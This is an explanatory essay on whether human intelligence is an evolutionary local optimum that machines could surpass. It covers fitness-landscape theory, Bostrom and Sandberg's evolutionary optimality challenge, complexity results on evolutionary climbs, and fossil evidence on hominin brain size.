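# Is human intelligence a local optimum of evolution that machines could surpass?

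## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Humans are the most intelligent animals to have evolved on Earth. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that we cannot infer from this how intelligent a machine could be. On their view, natural selection improved the human brain until further growth brought no net advantage, because food was scarce, a larger head would not fit through the birth canal, and nerve cells signal slowly. These limits come from biology and from the way our ancestors lived, and they do not apply to machines built from silicon and run on electric power. Human intelligence would then be a *local optimum*, better than the alternatives close to it but not the best possible, and machines might surpass it.

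The argument has several parts, and a reader can accept some of them while rejecting others. Written out, the premises are these:

1. Evolution stopped raising human intelligence, or slowed a great deal, at roughly the present level.
2. What held it there belongs to biology or to ancestral life, and not to physics.
3. People who build machines can escape those limits.
4. Known methods turn added resources (energy, chips, data) into added ability.

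If all four hold, builders with enough energy and materials could make machines more intelligent than any human.

The argument depends little on the claim that evolution has stopped. If selection were still raising human intelligence, the present level would not be a ceiling, and the case for room above it would if anything be stronger. The claim about physics matters much more, because a limit on every thinking system, whatever its material, would also apply to machines. Machines could also escape a biological limit without their builders knowing how to make them more intelligent. Head size does not limit a warehouse full of processors, but whether it reasons better than a person depends on what its builders know how to run on it, and we can learn rather little about that from studying evolution.

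### Who has made the claim

Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *Plenty of Room Above Us* that the human level is "not a natural plateau for intelligence" and attributed it to accidents such as the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that fits through a primate's birth canal. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) argued that human abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit", since they depend on a single organ with a limited number of cells, a small energy supply, slow communication and unreliable parts. He added two reasons that don't depend on evolutionary theory: cognitive ability varies a good deal among people and between species, and machines already match or beat humans at tasks such as calculation and game-playing.

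Introductory material on AI safety repeats the point. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, lists as its first key point that "There isn't a ceiling at human-level capabilities." The explainer site AISafety.info describes humans as "just the first generally intelligent system that worked". This differs slightly from Muehlhauser's idea, because the first design that works need not be even a local optimum. It may be an early design that evolution has had little time to improve.

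Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) make a more guarded version of the claim in *From AGI to ASI*. They think machines are unlikely to level off around human level, at least if one counts what many AI systems can do together as well as what one can do alone. They argue from the properties of digital machines, which people can speed up, enlarge and copy exactly, rather than from the history of the brain. (Co-author Shane Legg has also compared a brain with a data centre to make the case.) They allow that diminishing returns or hard limits on computing might determine how capable machines can become.

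### Intelligence, fitness and kinds of optimum

Intelligence here means ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks, such as planning, learning, reasoning, remembering, communicating and solving unfamiliar problems. Carlsmith uses the word for a similarly loose cluster of abilities. Genewein and colleagues use as a guide a stricter measure, which Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. It scores an agent by its average performance over every task that a computer program could define, with simpler tasks counting for more. Nobody can calculate that score exactly, and Genewein and colleagues do not apply it literally. The measure gives some meaning to the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, with some systems far above others, though some critics doubt that "more intelligent" has a clear meaning at all. A *superintelligence* would be a system far better than any human at nearly all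 cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a system to outperform large groups of human experts.

*Fitness* is an organism's expected success in leaving descendants. Gene variants whose bearers leave more descendants become more common, so natural selection tends to raise fitness. If selection is described as a search, fitness is its *objective*, the quantity that the search raises, though this doesn't imply that selection has a purpose. A machine-learning system has a different objective, usually a training score that its builders chose.

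Biologists often picture evolution as a climb over a *fitness landscape*. Each point in the landscape is a possible genotype (an organism's full set of gene variants), its height is that genotype's fitness, and neighbouring points are one mutation apart. A population moves uphill, mostly in short steps, because mutations usually change it a little at a time and selection keeps the changes that raise fitness. A *local optimum* is a hilltop, a design that every small change makes worse but some large change might improve. The *global optimum* is the best of all possible designs. A *constrained optimum* is the best design available under some limit, such as the amount of food available, and it changes when that limit is lifted.

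An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose an ancestral animal needs 1,600 kilocalories a day for everything except its brain. Each 100 cubic centimetres of brain uses another 30 kilocalories a day and adds 0.1 surviving offspring, as long as the animal can meet the brain's energy needs. If the animal finds 2,020 kilocalories a day, it has 420 left for the brain, enough for 1,400 cubic centimetres. That brain would use about a fifth of the animal's energy, close to the real human share. An animal with a bigger brain would run short of energy every day and die before breeding.

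If the food supply rises to 2,200 kilocalories, the animal can feed a brain of 2,000 cubic centimetres, and selection can get there gradually because each increase in size improves fitness. But suppose the layout of the nerve fibres also matters. The old layout works best at 1,400 cubic centimetres, a very different one works well at 2,000, and anything in between is a poor compromise.

| Brain size (cm³) | Offspring: only food matters, 2,020 kcal | Offspring: only food matters, 2,200 kcal | Offspring: layout matters too, 2,200 kcal |
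|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 1,400 | **3.0** | 3.0 | **3.0** (local optimum) |
| 1,500 | 0 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 1,700 | 0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 0 | **3.6** | 3.6 (global optimum) |
| 2,100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If food is the only limit, the best size rises from 1,400 to 2,000 when food becomes plentiful. But the population stays at 1,400 if layout matters too. A better design exists at 2,000, but animals at 1,500 and 1,700 leave fewer offspring than those at 1,400, so selection keeps pushing the population back.

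Most of the limits in the popular claim are movable. Scarce food plainly is, and so is the width of the birth canal. That width does reflect a *trade-off*, a gain in one trait that worsens another, because the pelvis must also allow upright walking. Slow neurons are harder to classify, since evolution may have had no faster material available or may have become locked into a slow one early. "Local optimum" is therefore a rather loose name for what Muehlhauser and others describe. This matters in practice because a builder can overcome a limit like scarce food by buying more energy, but can escape a true local optimum only by finding a different design.

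### A peak of fitness need not be a peak of intelligence

Suppose that in the example a bigger brain always makes an animal cleverer. When food is scarce, fitness still peaks at 1,400 cubic centimetres, because an animal with a brain of 2,000 would be cleverer but would starve. Selection favours cleverness only so far as it leads to more descendants.

Selection can work against higher intelligence even when food is not the constraint. A mutation might improve every kind of reasoning but delay adulthood by two years. If more of its carriers die before they breed, so that they leave 2.8 children on average where others leave 3.0, selection will remove it. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) describes a real trade-off of this type. A longer period of growth after birth would have allowed smaller heads at birth and reduced the demand for energy around that time, but slow maturation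 was much riskier for our ancestors than it is now. The paper also cites studies, mostly from the 1970s and 1980s, that found a negative correlation between IQ and fertility in many modern societies. This correlation cannot show what selection did in the distant past, but it does show that higher intelligence does not always go with having more children.

So even if the human brain were at a peak of fitness, it would not necessarily be at a peak of intelligence. Someone who searched for intelligence directly would be optimizing for something different. The Conversation's *what is superintelligence?* similarly argues that natural evolution is a wasteful guide for re-running evolution on a computer because it does not select only for intelligence, and that a human-directed process might find many shortcuts.

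The distinction can also work against the claim. The less intelligence contributed to fitness, the less we can learn about its limits from where evolution stopped. But if intelligence greatly increased fitness throughout human ancestry and selection still could not raise it further, something prevented the increase, possibly a limit that also applies to machines. Anyone who argues that greater intelligence is possible because selection for it was weak has to show that selection was weak, or else identify what prevented the increase.

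### If it would be an improvement, why have we not evolved it?

Bostrom and Sandberg, then both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offered a method for identifying such blocks. They were writing about human enhancement, meaning drugs, genetic changes and other interventions that improve a healthy person's abilities. They thought people were partly justified in distrusting such interventions because "nature knows best". Evolution has produced organs far more complex than anything engineers have made, and attempts to improve on them often backfire. They therefore proposed asking the same question about every enhancement, which they called the *evolutionary optimality challenge*: if the change would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved it? Without a good answer, we should suspect a hidden drawback. They allowed for three types of answer.

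Evolution tuned the human body to trade-offs that have since changed. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of body mass but uses about 20 per cent of the energy, and in newborns its share of metabolism reaches 60 per cent. That was a heavy demand on a forager. Food is now plentiful in rich countries, and caesarean sections partly remove the limit on head size at birth, so a moderate increase in brain growth before birth might now be beneficial, though it would once have been harmful. Bostrom and Sandberg report that the selection differential for brain weight (roughly, the gap between those who bred and the whole population) was only 0.0004 per generation during the Pleistocene, the ice-age epoch, and they take this to show that trade-offs held brain size back. The figure fits that explanation, but it would fit about as well if extra brain had brought little benefit.

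**Evolution's objective differs from ours.** We may want things that do nothing for fitness. Contraception is the obvious example, since an easy way to turn off reproduction would not have increased fitness. Mathematical ability may be another. Bostrom and Sandberg argue that if this mismatch explains why we did not evolve more of it, greater ability must have lowered fitness somehow. They say anyone who proposes increasing it should be able to identify the drawback and explain why it is worth accepting, a step enthusiasts tend to skip. If they can't identify a plausible drawback, the worry about a hidden one remains.

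**Restrictions on what evolution can reach.** Evolution has failed to produce some traits that would have raised fitness. Bostrom and Sandberg divide these failures into inability, entrapment and lag.

Inability means that biology cannot make the thing at all. Proteins working in water cannot produce a titanium skeleton or, probably, a high-performance silicon chip. Entrapment means that evolution is stuck on a local optimum, and the chapter's example is the human appendix. It easily becomes infected, and before surgery the infection often killed people while they were young, so our ancestors would apparently have been better off without one. But a smaller appendix becomes infected more often than a larger one. Unless evolution could remove the organ in a single step, each small reduction would have made matters worse, so the appendix stayed. The example is medically uncertain, since the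 appendix does have a limited immune function. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the chapter, makes the example explicitly conditional. It also explains that an engineer might succeed here because a person can start from the goal, work backwards to the full set of changes, and make them all at once.

Lag means evolution has not had enough time. By Bostrom and Sandberg's figures, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent needs about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it. With an advantage of 10 per cent, it needs 92 generations. Meanwhile the climate, the diseases and the neighbours change, so the population may never reach a peak. If lag is the right account of human intelligence, we have not reached a local optimum.

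### From enhancing humans to building machines

None of this was about computers, and it applies to them only in part. Bostrom and Sandberg's optimism about changed trade-offs and mismatched objectives rests on the ease of altering something that already works. They compare it to putting new wheels on a car for icy roads, which takes far less skill than building the car. Even a mediocre technician could turn a good car into a device for collecting rainwater. Someone who builds a thinking machine has no working organism to adjust and must build the whole thing, so the comparison gives no reason to think the job will be easy. The 2021 chapter adds in a footnote that at more advanced stages of technology it becomes more reasonable to assume that we can beat evolution at its own game, but this is an assumption about future engineering that the rest of their scheme does not establish.

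The argument from evolution's restrictions carries over to machines more directly, because machine builders already use silicon, can plan ahead, and need not keep every intermediate version alive and breeding. But Bostrom and Sandberg's caution about arguments from inability also applies here. If evolution lacked one means to a result but could have reached it by another, we still have to explain why it did not. Evolution could not make chips, but it could make more neurons, so trade-offs or entrapment must explain why it stopped adding them.

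Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) treats the brain's energy use as proof that a system this capable can run on that much energy. Other designs might do the same mental work with far less, so the brain's energy use doesn't show how much such a system needs.

The evolutionary argument also leaves open how far away the maximum is. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) grants that we have no reason to place human intelligence at or near a limit, but adds that we have little reason to place the limit far above it. I find no answer to this in the evolutionary argument, which can explain why evolution stopped at one local optimum but not how high any other optimum is.

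The same goes for the premise that more resources produce more ability. Genewein and colleagues set out two possibilities. If each further step in ability requires multiplying computing power, progress will be slow even while computing power grows exponentially. If ability grows in proportion to computing power, it will grow exponentially too. They think nobody can yet give a definitive answer, and the history of the human brain does not favour either possibility.

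## What the theory of evolution says about stopping at local optima

In 1932 the American geneticist Sewall Wright drew the possible gene combinations of a species as a map, with contour lines for fitness. The map had many peaks separated by valleys. He wrote that "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", but he worried that higher peaks might lie across valleys that selection would not let the species cross. His answer was that species often live in small, partly separate groups. Chance changes in gene frequencies could take one group through a valley, and its migrants could then spread the better combination. Ronald Fisher, his chief opponent, replied that environments keep changing, so a large population would go on evolving anyway. It is still unclear whether Wright's mechanism matters much in nature.

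The popular claim that evolution left humans on a lower peak repeats Wright's worry and relies on one of his assumptions. As Kaznatcheev (2013) pointed out in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, Wright took for granted that a population reaches the nearest peak in a reasonable time. The claim therefore requires both that the landscape has lower peaks and that our ancestors had time to climb one.

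### Genotypes as strings of bits

In the simplest formal version of a fitness landscape, a genotype has n positions, and the gene at each position comes in two variants, 0 and 1. There are then 2^n possible genotypes, and each has n neighbours that differ from it by a single mutation. With three positions, the genotypes are the corners of a cube. Each genotype is assigned a fitness value.

Theorists describing evolution on a fitness landscape usually assume that mutations are rare, so each one spreads or dies out before the next arrives, and that selection is strong, so only improvements spread. The whole population then sits at one corner of the landscape and moves along an edge whenever a mutation leading to a fitter neighbour spreads. It stops at a corner with no fitter neighbour, which is called a peak, or local optimum.

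If each mutation is either always helpful or always harmful, whatever the other positions contain, the landscape has a single peak, and any climb reaches it in at most one step per position. So a population can get stuck on a lower peak only if there is *epistasis*, meaning that one mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present. Epistasis that only changes how much a mutation helps doesn't create lower peaks. They can arise only when a mutation helps in one genotype and harms in another.

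Here is an invented case with three positions, where capital letters mark the new variants.

| First two positions | Fitness with c | Fitness with C |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Ab | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| aB | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| AB | 1.10 | 1.08 |

A biologist who studied only the first two positions would conclude from the column for c that the population is stuck at its starting point, abc, which has a fitness of 1.00. Mutation A alone lowers fitness to 0.95 and mutation B alone lowers it to 0.97, although the two together would raise it to 1.10. Geneticists call this pattern reciprocal sign epistasis, because whether each mutation helps or harms depends on whether the other is present.

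But the third position allows a detour from abc to abC (1.02), then AbC (1.05), then ABC (1.08) and finally, by losing C again, ABc (1.10), with fitness rising at every step. This route takes four mutations instead of two, and because C is gained and then lost, comparing the first and last genotypes would not reveal it. Kaznatcheev uses a detour of this kind to show that reciprocal sign epistasis, which every landscape with several peaks must contain, does not guarantee a second peak. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with enough positions, a landscape can have a single peak even though almost every pair of positions shows reciprocal sign epistasis in almost any genotype.

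### How many peaks to expect

The biologist Stuart Kauffman and his co-workers built the *NK model* to study how often such traps occur as the amount of epistasis varies. Fitness in this model is the sum of N contributions, one per position (N is the n used above). Each contribution depends on the variant at that position and at K others, and the modeller fills in the values at random. If K is 0, there is no epistasis and the landscape has one peak. If K is N − 1, the landscape is fully random, because a single mutation changes every contribution and the fitness of a genotype therefore gives no information about the fitness of its neighbours.

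On a fully random landscape, we can calculate the expected number of peaks. The fitness values of a genotype and its n neighbours are independent draws from the same distribution, so each of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the highest. The genotype is a peak if its own value is the highest, which has probability 1/(n + 1). Since there are 2^n genotypes, the expected number of peaks is 2^n/(n + 1). For n = 20, that is about 49,900 peaks among 1,048,576 genotypes. A climber on this landscape would almost certainly stop at a peak that is not the highest.

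How much is lost by stopping at a local peak depends on how the random fitness values are distributed. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average peak has a fitness of 21/22, or about 0.95, and no genotype can exceed 1. If they follow a bell curve, the average peak is about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of the million genotypes is about 4.9 above it. Both landscapes have the same expected number of peaks, so one cannot tell from the number of peaks how much better the best genotype is than an average peak.

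Real fitness landscapes are not fully random, since related genotypes tend to have similar fitness. Most of the small landscapes that biologists have measured fall between smooth and fully random.

### Ridges in many dimensions

Wright's map had only two dimensions, so a walker on a hilltop has few directions to try. Genotypes have thousands of dimensions or more, and a genotype with a thousand positions is a peak only if all thousand single changes make it worse. The theoretical biologist Sergey Gavrilets used reasoning like this to argue that the picture of isolated peaks is misleading, and that ridges of well-adapted genotypes run through the whole space.

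His argument goes roughly as follows. Suppose that a fraction p of genotypes work and the rest don't. A working genotype with n positions then has about np working neighbours. If np is greater than one, a population can usually keep moving from one working genotype to another, and most working genotypes belong to one connected network. With a thousand positions, this needs only slightly more than one genotype in a thousand to work.

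The argument assumes that all working genotypes are about equally fit and are scattered at random. It also requires a population to have enough time to drift along the network, since selection gives no direction when fitness is equal. Fitness need not rise along a ridge that joins two designs. Evolving a better human brain would require a chain of ancestors, all able to survive and breed, with no large loss of fitness along the way. The number of dimensions makes such a chain more plausible but cannot establish that one exists.

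Extra dimensions also help only if the new positions interact with those that create the trap. In the worked example, C opened a route because it changed the effect of A from harmful to helpful. If C had only added 0.02 to the fitness of every genotype, the population would have moved from abc to abC and faced the same trap. Srivastava and colleagues describe the same problem on a large scale in the NK model. If K stays fixed while the number of positions grows, the chance of an uphill path between distant genotypes falls towards zero, because small groups of interacting positions contain traps that no mutation elsewhere can undo. These landscapes are less rugged than the fully random one but harder to cross. On a fully random landscape with four variants at each position, as in DNA, an average peak can be reached by uphill paths from about 53 per cent of all genotypes.

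Even where a path to a higher peak exists, a population may not take it. Srivastava and colleagues cite simulations in which extra variants at each position created more uphill paths to the highest peak but made a climb less likely to end there. In another simulation, of evolving two-dimensional shapes, 68 per cent of climbs ended on a local peak. The other 32 per cent were still moving among equally fit genotypes after a million steps. So we can't assume either that high-dimensional landscapes let populations reach higher peaks or that they trap them on local ones.

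### Climbs too long to finish

A population can stop too early, on a peak that isn't the highest. Kaznatcheev considered another problem, that reaching any peak might take too long.

A population can take a very long time to reach a peak even if every step improves its fitness. In a genome with three positions, for example, the genotypes 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101 and 100 could have fitness values 1 to 8, in that order. Each differs from the one before by a single mutation, so a population could visit all eight in seven steps. With 20 positions, the same pattern gives a climb of 1,048,575 steps, and each added position roughly doubles the length. But in this landscape the peak at 100 is also one mutation away from the start at 000, so a population would reach it in a single step if the right mutation occurred. Showing that evolution can't reach a peak quickly therefore requires a landscape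 without such shortcuts.

Kaznatcheev obtained one from a puzzle that computer scientists had already studied. The puzzle has a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule specifies a position for each of two switches and adds a fixed number of points to the score if at least one of them is in its specified position. The player may flip one switch at a time, and only if the flip raises the total score. Alejandro Schäffer and Mihalis Yannakakis had proved in 1991 that for some lists of rules and some starting positions, every sequence of permitted flips is exponentially long.

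To turn the puzzle into an NK landscape, Kaznatcheev made every switch a position in the genotype and added one more position for every rule. The fitness contribution of a rule's position depends on its own variant and on the two switches in the rule, so K is 2. The contribution equals the points from the rule, plus one extra point if the rule's position holds variant 1. The population starts with a 1 at every rule's position. Changing any of these would lower fitness by a point, so the only mutations that raise fitness are the puzzle's permitted flips, and every climb on the landscape corresponds to a sequence of flips. Some climbs must therefore be exponentially long, whichever improvement is taken at each step. Kaznatcheev proves that there is a constant c greater than zero such that, for infinitely many genotype lengths n, some landscape and starting genotype require at least 2^(cn) steps.

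That result holds for any process that moves uphill one mutation at a time. Kaznatcheev added a broader result that depends on the conjecture that no fast procedure solves every problem in the puzzle's class. This conjecture is unproved but widely believed. If it is true, no evolutionary mechanism can quickly find a peak on every NK landscape with K = 2, even with sex, drift or large mutations.

He also adapted a theorem by Jiří Matoušek and Tibor Szabó to landscapes that look easy, with one peak and no reciprocal sign epistasis. From every genotype, some uphill path reaches the peak in at most n steps. But a population that picks at random among the available improvements keeps leaving the short path, and will very probably need a number of steps that grows faster than any power of n.

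Later work has narrowed down which interactions make climbs long. Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons (2019), in *Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints*, studied genotypes with two variants per position and only pairwise interactions between positions. If the network of interactions contains no loops, a climb with n positions takes at most n(n + 1)/2 steps, or 500,500 for a thousand positions. With loops, some climbs can be exponentially long even when each position interacts with at most three others. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, showed that sparse interactions can make every climb from a chosen start exponentially long. They built their landscapes from a chain of eight-position blocks with mostly pairwise interactions.

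These worst-case results prove that very long climbs exist from some starting points on some landscapes, which mathematicians designed to be difficult. Srivastava and colleagues discuss an example from a 2019 paper by Kaznatcheev with only 120 positions, where a population that completed one improvement every second would need longer than the age of the universe to reach a local optimum. They caution against drawing conclusions about nature from it, because nobody knows whether such landscapes occur in nature and because the models greatly simplify evolution.

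Nobody has mapped how the gene variants that affect the human brain combine in their effects on fitness, so we do not know whether the brain's climb to a local peak is short or long. The theorems also do not measure how much improvement remains. A population on an endless climb might have gained nearly all the available fitness early, or it might have most of the gain still ahead. Kaznatcheev would prefer biologists to stop assuming that organisms sit at local peaks and to treat them as always having room to adapt. That is a reasonable default without evidence of a peak, but his theorem does not show that any particular species is still climbing.

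*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to applying such results to minds. Choosing the best action in every situation would take an astronomical amount of computation, so several theories in cognitive science propose that evolution gave us methods that need less, such as simple rules of thumb or separate modules for separate tasks. The paper formalizes evolution's task under three of these theories and proves that it is also intractable in general, which means the theories move the difficulty from the brain to its evolution. Like Kaznatcheev's theorem, this proof covers the general problem and not the particular case that our ancestors faced. But it weakens any argument that human thinking must be close to the best a brain could do because evolution had so long to work on it.

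### Searching for something new

Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, asked how long evolution needs to find a genetic sequence with a function that no existing sequence performs. In their basic model, a sequence succeeds if it matches an ideal sequence closely enough. The fitness landscape is flat everywhere else, so the population has no slope to climb and drifts.

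Because DNA has four letters, a random sequence differs from the ideal one at about three quarters of its positions. A population that has drifted closer than that will tend to drift away again, since there are more ways to get worse than to get better. If success requires fewer than three quarters of the letters to differ, the expected search time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, even when the search starts only a few mutations from success. Bacteria have had fewer than 10^14 generations since life began, which Chatterjee and colleagues show is far too few for genes of realistic length. Searching with many populations in parallel does not solve the problem if they start far away, and exchanging genes speeds up the search too little to matter. Chatterjee and colleagues extend the exponential result to some fitness landscapes with broad slopes.

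Evolution has found new functions, so Chatterjee and colleagues looked for a process that would make the search feasible. They propose that gene duplication keeps producing new copies of a sequence that is already close to the target, so the search can continue even though most copies drift away and fail. For example, a sequence of 1,000 letters has 3,000 possible single-letter changes. If it is two mutations from the target, the first change must be one of the two correct ones and the second must be the one remaining, so about one attempt in 4.5 million goes straight to the target. A large population that keeps making copies can make that many attempts.

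If evolution innovates this way, it finds designs that are a few changes away from existing ones. A very different kind of nervous system might be better than ours and yet never have evolved, which would support the argument that machine builders can reach designs evolution can't. However, the model fits a new gene more naturally than a larger brain. Brains can grow gradually, and selection can keep enlarging them if each increase improves fitness.

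### Populations that sit on no peak

All of this assumes a fixed landscape and a population that moves only uphill. Without those assumptions, a population may never settle on a peak, even a nearby one.

In a finite population, some harmful mutations spread and some helpful ones vanish by luck, a process called drift. Geneticists commonly put the long-term effective size of the human population, the size that matters for drift, at around 10,000. At that size, selection has little effect on a mutation that changes fitness by less than about one part in 20,000. Ancestral humans could therefore have stayed somewhat below a peak indefinitely, with many small improvements available that selection was too weak to spread. Drift also limits very long climbs. If fitness rises tenfold in total, and each step raises it by at least one part in 20,000, the climb has at most about 46,000 steps. An exponentially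 long climb would have to consist mostly of smaller steps, and the population would start to drift before finishing it. This bound is rough, and Srivastava and colleagues list the effect of drift on long climbs as an open question.

Drift can also carry a population across a valley, as Wright hoped. The whole population does not have to descend. In the worked example without C, a few carriers of A, with a fitness of 0.95, might survive long enough for one of them to acquire B, and the double mutant could then spread. Sex makes this harder, because a rare AB individual mates with common ab individuals and their offspring often inherit only one of the two mutations. Sex might therefore have helped to keep our ancestors on a peak once they had reached one.

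Bostrom and Sandberg's account of lag allows for peaks that move before a population reaches them. Changing conditions can also open and close routes. Suppose that abC has a fitness of 1.02 in wet centuries and 0.98 in dry ones. The route round the trap is then open for part of the time, and a population that looks stuck in one period may move on in the next. Change can also lower the peak a population sits on. Srivastava and colleagues cite simulations in which changing conditions helped sexual populations escape local peaks, which gives some support to Fisher's reply to Wright.

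Sometimes the fitness of a trait depends on what everyone else is doing. Suppose that a slightly bigger brain lets its owner outwit neighbours and take some of their food. While the mutation is rare, its carriers leave 3.2 offspring where others leave 3.0. Once everyone has it, the advantage disappears, but everyone still has to feed the bigger brain, and the average falls to 2.9. Going back doesn't help either, because a small-brained individual would now lose out to its neighbours. Selection favoured every step, yet the population ended up worse off. A fixed fitness landscape cannot represent this, and the idea of a local optimum doesn't clearly apply. Srivastava and colleagues describe recent theoretical work in which such interactions keep evolution going steadily without reaching an endpoint. If competition between people drove much of the growth of human intelligence, its present level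 may be the point where the drawbacks of a bigger brain came to equal its advantage over rivals.

A population can also seem to have stopped at a local optimum when it has not. *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* describes evolution as long periods of stasis near saddle points, interrupted by fast transitions between them. A saddle point is a place where most directions lead down but at least one leads up, like a mountain pass. Saddle points far outnumber peaks in the mathematical models for which results exist. A trait may therefore stay the same for a long time because a rare mutation has not yet occurred, so its stability alone is weak evidence that it has reached a peak.

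### A stalled search that found another way on

Muro, Ballesteros and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition*, argue that complex cells arose when living things ran into a limit of this kind and got past it. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi. For almost half the history of life, there were only simpler cells, like those of bacteria.

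Muro and colleagues compared the average lengths of genes and proteins in 6,519 species. In bacteria and similar organisms, nearly all of each gene codes for protein, so average protein length rises with average gene length, up to about 1,500 DNA letters per gene and 500 building blocks per protein. In species with longer genes, proteins stay at about that length, and the additional, non-coding DNA helps regulate how the gene is used. Muro and colleagues infer that evolution relied on ever longer proteins to control cells until useful ones became too hard to find, and that regulation by non-coding DNA then opened another route to complexity.

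The break in the data is clear, and any account of complex cells has to fit it. The idea of a stalled search is more speculative. To support it, Muro and colleagues divide the time evolution took to reach each group of organisms by that group's average gene length, and find that this "computational cost" is highest near 1,500 letters. But in their model gene length grows exponentially with time, and time divided by any exponentially growing length rises and then falls, peaking when the length is e (about 2.72) times its starting value. A peak would appear whether or not any search had become harder. The peak's position does count in their favour, because their estimated starting length of 554 letters puts it at about 1,506, very close to where proteins stop growing. That coincidence is notable, but it could have another cause.

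If they are right, the case resembles the popular claim about brains in that a limit held for a very long time and came from a particular way of building things, not from physics. It differs in that evolution got past the limit without an engineer. Complex cells probably began when one simple cell started living inside another, a far larger change than a point mutation. That change took well over a billion years to appear, much longer than animals with brains have existed.

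### "Local optimum" as a hypothesis

Evolutionary theory allows several accounts of where human intelligence stands. Our ancestors may have reached a fitness peak, lingered at a saddle point, or been partway up a long climb. They may also have been following a moving peak, or competing with one another in ways that no fixed fitness landscape can describe. Natural selection can produce any of these, so the fact that we evolved doesn't show that we are at a local optimum. That hypothesis needs evidence specific to humans.

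We cannot directly prove that humans are at a local optimum. The human genome has about three billion letters, each of which could change to three others, so there are about nine billion possible single-letter mutations before we count duplications and deletions. A proof would have to show that every one of these changes lowers fitness in the conditions under which our ancestors lived. Kaznatcheev noted in 2013 that biologists had not done this even for the immune cells that adapt to an infection within days. These cells typically stop after six to eight mutations, which suggests a peak, but nobody had isolated the adapted cells and tested all their single mutations. A more practical test for humans is to apply Bostrom and Sandberg's challenge to one trait at a time.

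Even a positive result would not show that a better design exists, because the global optimum would pass the same test.

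## What fossils and comparisons between species show about limits on brains

Brains rarely fossilise, but a fossil braincase shows roughly how large the brain inside it was. Anthropologists used to measure the volume by making a cast of the space and seeing how much water it displaced, and they now mostly use CT scans. Volume is a crude guide to intelligence because it does not show how many neurons an extinct animal had or how they were connected. Apart from stone tools and other remains, there is little other evidence.

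### Four million years of brain size

Tattersall (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, collects average brain volumes for hominins, which are humans and our extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. Chimpanzee brains average 405 cm³.

| Hominin | Approximate age | Average volume (cm³) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3.0 million years | 446 | 4 |
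| *Homo habilis* | 2 to 1.5 million years | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (Kenya) | 1.6 million years | 825 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java, China) | 1.3 to 0.1 million years | 959 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000 to 200,000 years | 1,227 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 175,000 to 40,000 years | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late ice age | 50,000 to 12,000 years | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | present | 1,330 | over 500 |

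Several of these averages come from a handful of skulls, and Tattersall suspects that some of the species names cover more than one species. It is still clear that brains stayed near ape size for millions of years and then roughly tripled within the last two million. Stone tools appeared more than 2.6 million years ago, but australopith brains did not grow afterwards, so the tools don't mark the start of this growth.

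The growth came in bursts. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined data from fourteen studies and sorted the fossils into 100,000-year intervals. Brain size was fairly level from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, rose until 1.5 million years ago, stayed level until 0.7 million years ago, and then rose until near the end of the ice age.

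Hominin brains also grew larger separately in different places. In Java, *Homo erectus* skulls average 917 cm³ at the oldest major site and 1,148 cm³ at one about 110,000 years old, while Neanderthal brains were growing in Europe and our ancestors' brains in Africa. Other hominins kept small brains, so whatever limited brain size did not stop every hominin at the same point. *Homo naledi* lived about 300,000 years ago with a brain of about 512 cm³, and the one measured skull of *Homo floresiensis*, from about 100,000 years ago, held 426 cm³.

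Human brains may have reached their present size by about 300,000 years ago. Two skulls of that age from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco have internal volumes of 1,375 and 1,467 cm³, well within the modern range. This gives some support to the premise that evolution stopped near the present level, but only for size, because the brain's wiring could have kept changing while its volume stayed the same.

### Have brains shrunk since the ice age?

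In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues argued that human brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago. They looked for dates at which the trend in brain size changed across 987 skulls, ranging from an ape almost ten million years old to people of the last century. They proposed, drawing a comparison with ants, that people in complex societies can rely on what others know, so each person needs a smaller brain.

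Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?*, objected that the sample could not support the conclusion. More than half of the skulls (578) date from the last 100 years, while only 23 date from the period that matters, between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. The recent skulls include 165 from Australian hunter-gatherers, who had never gone through the social change that supposedly made brains smaller. Villmoare and Grabowski kept only modern humans, averaged the skulls within each century and found no change in brain size near 3,000 years ago. They concluded that human brain size has been "remarkably stable" over the last 300,000 years.

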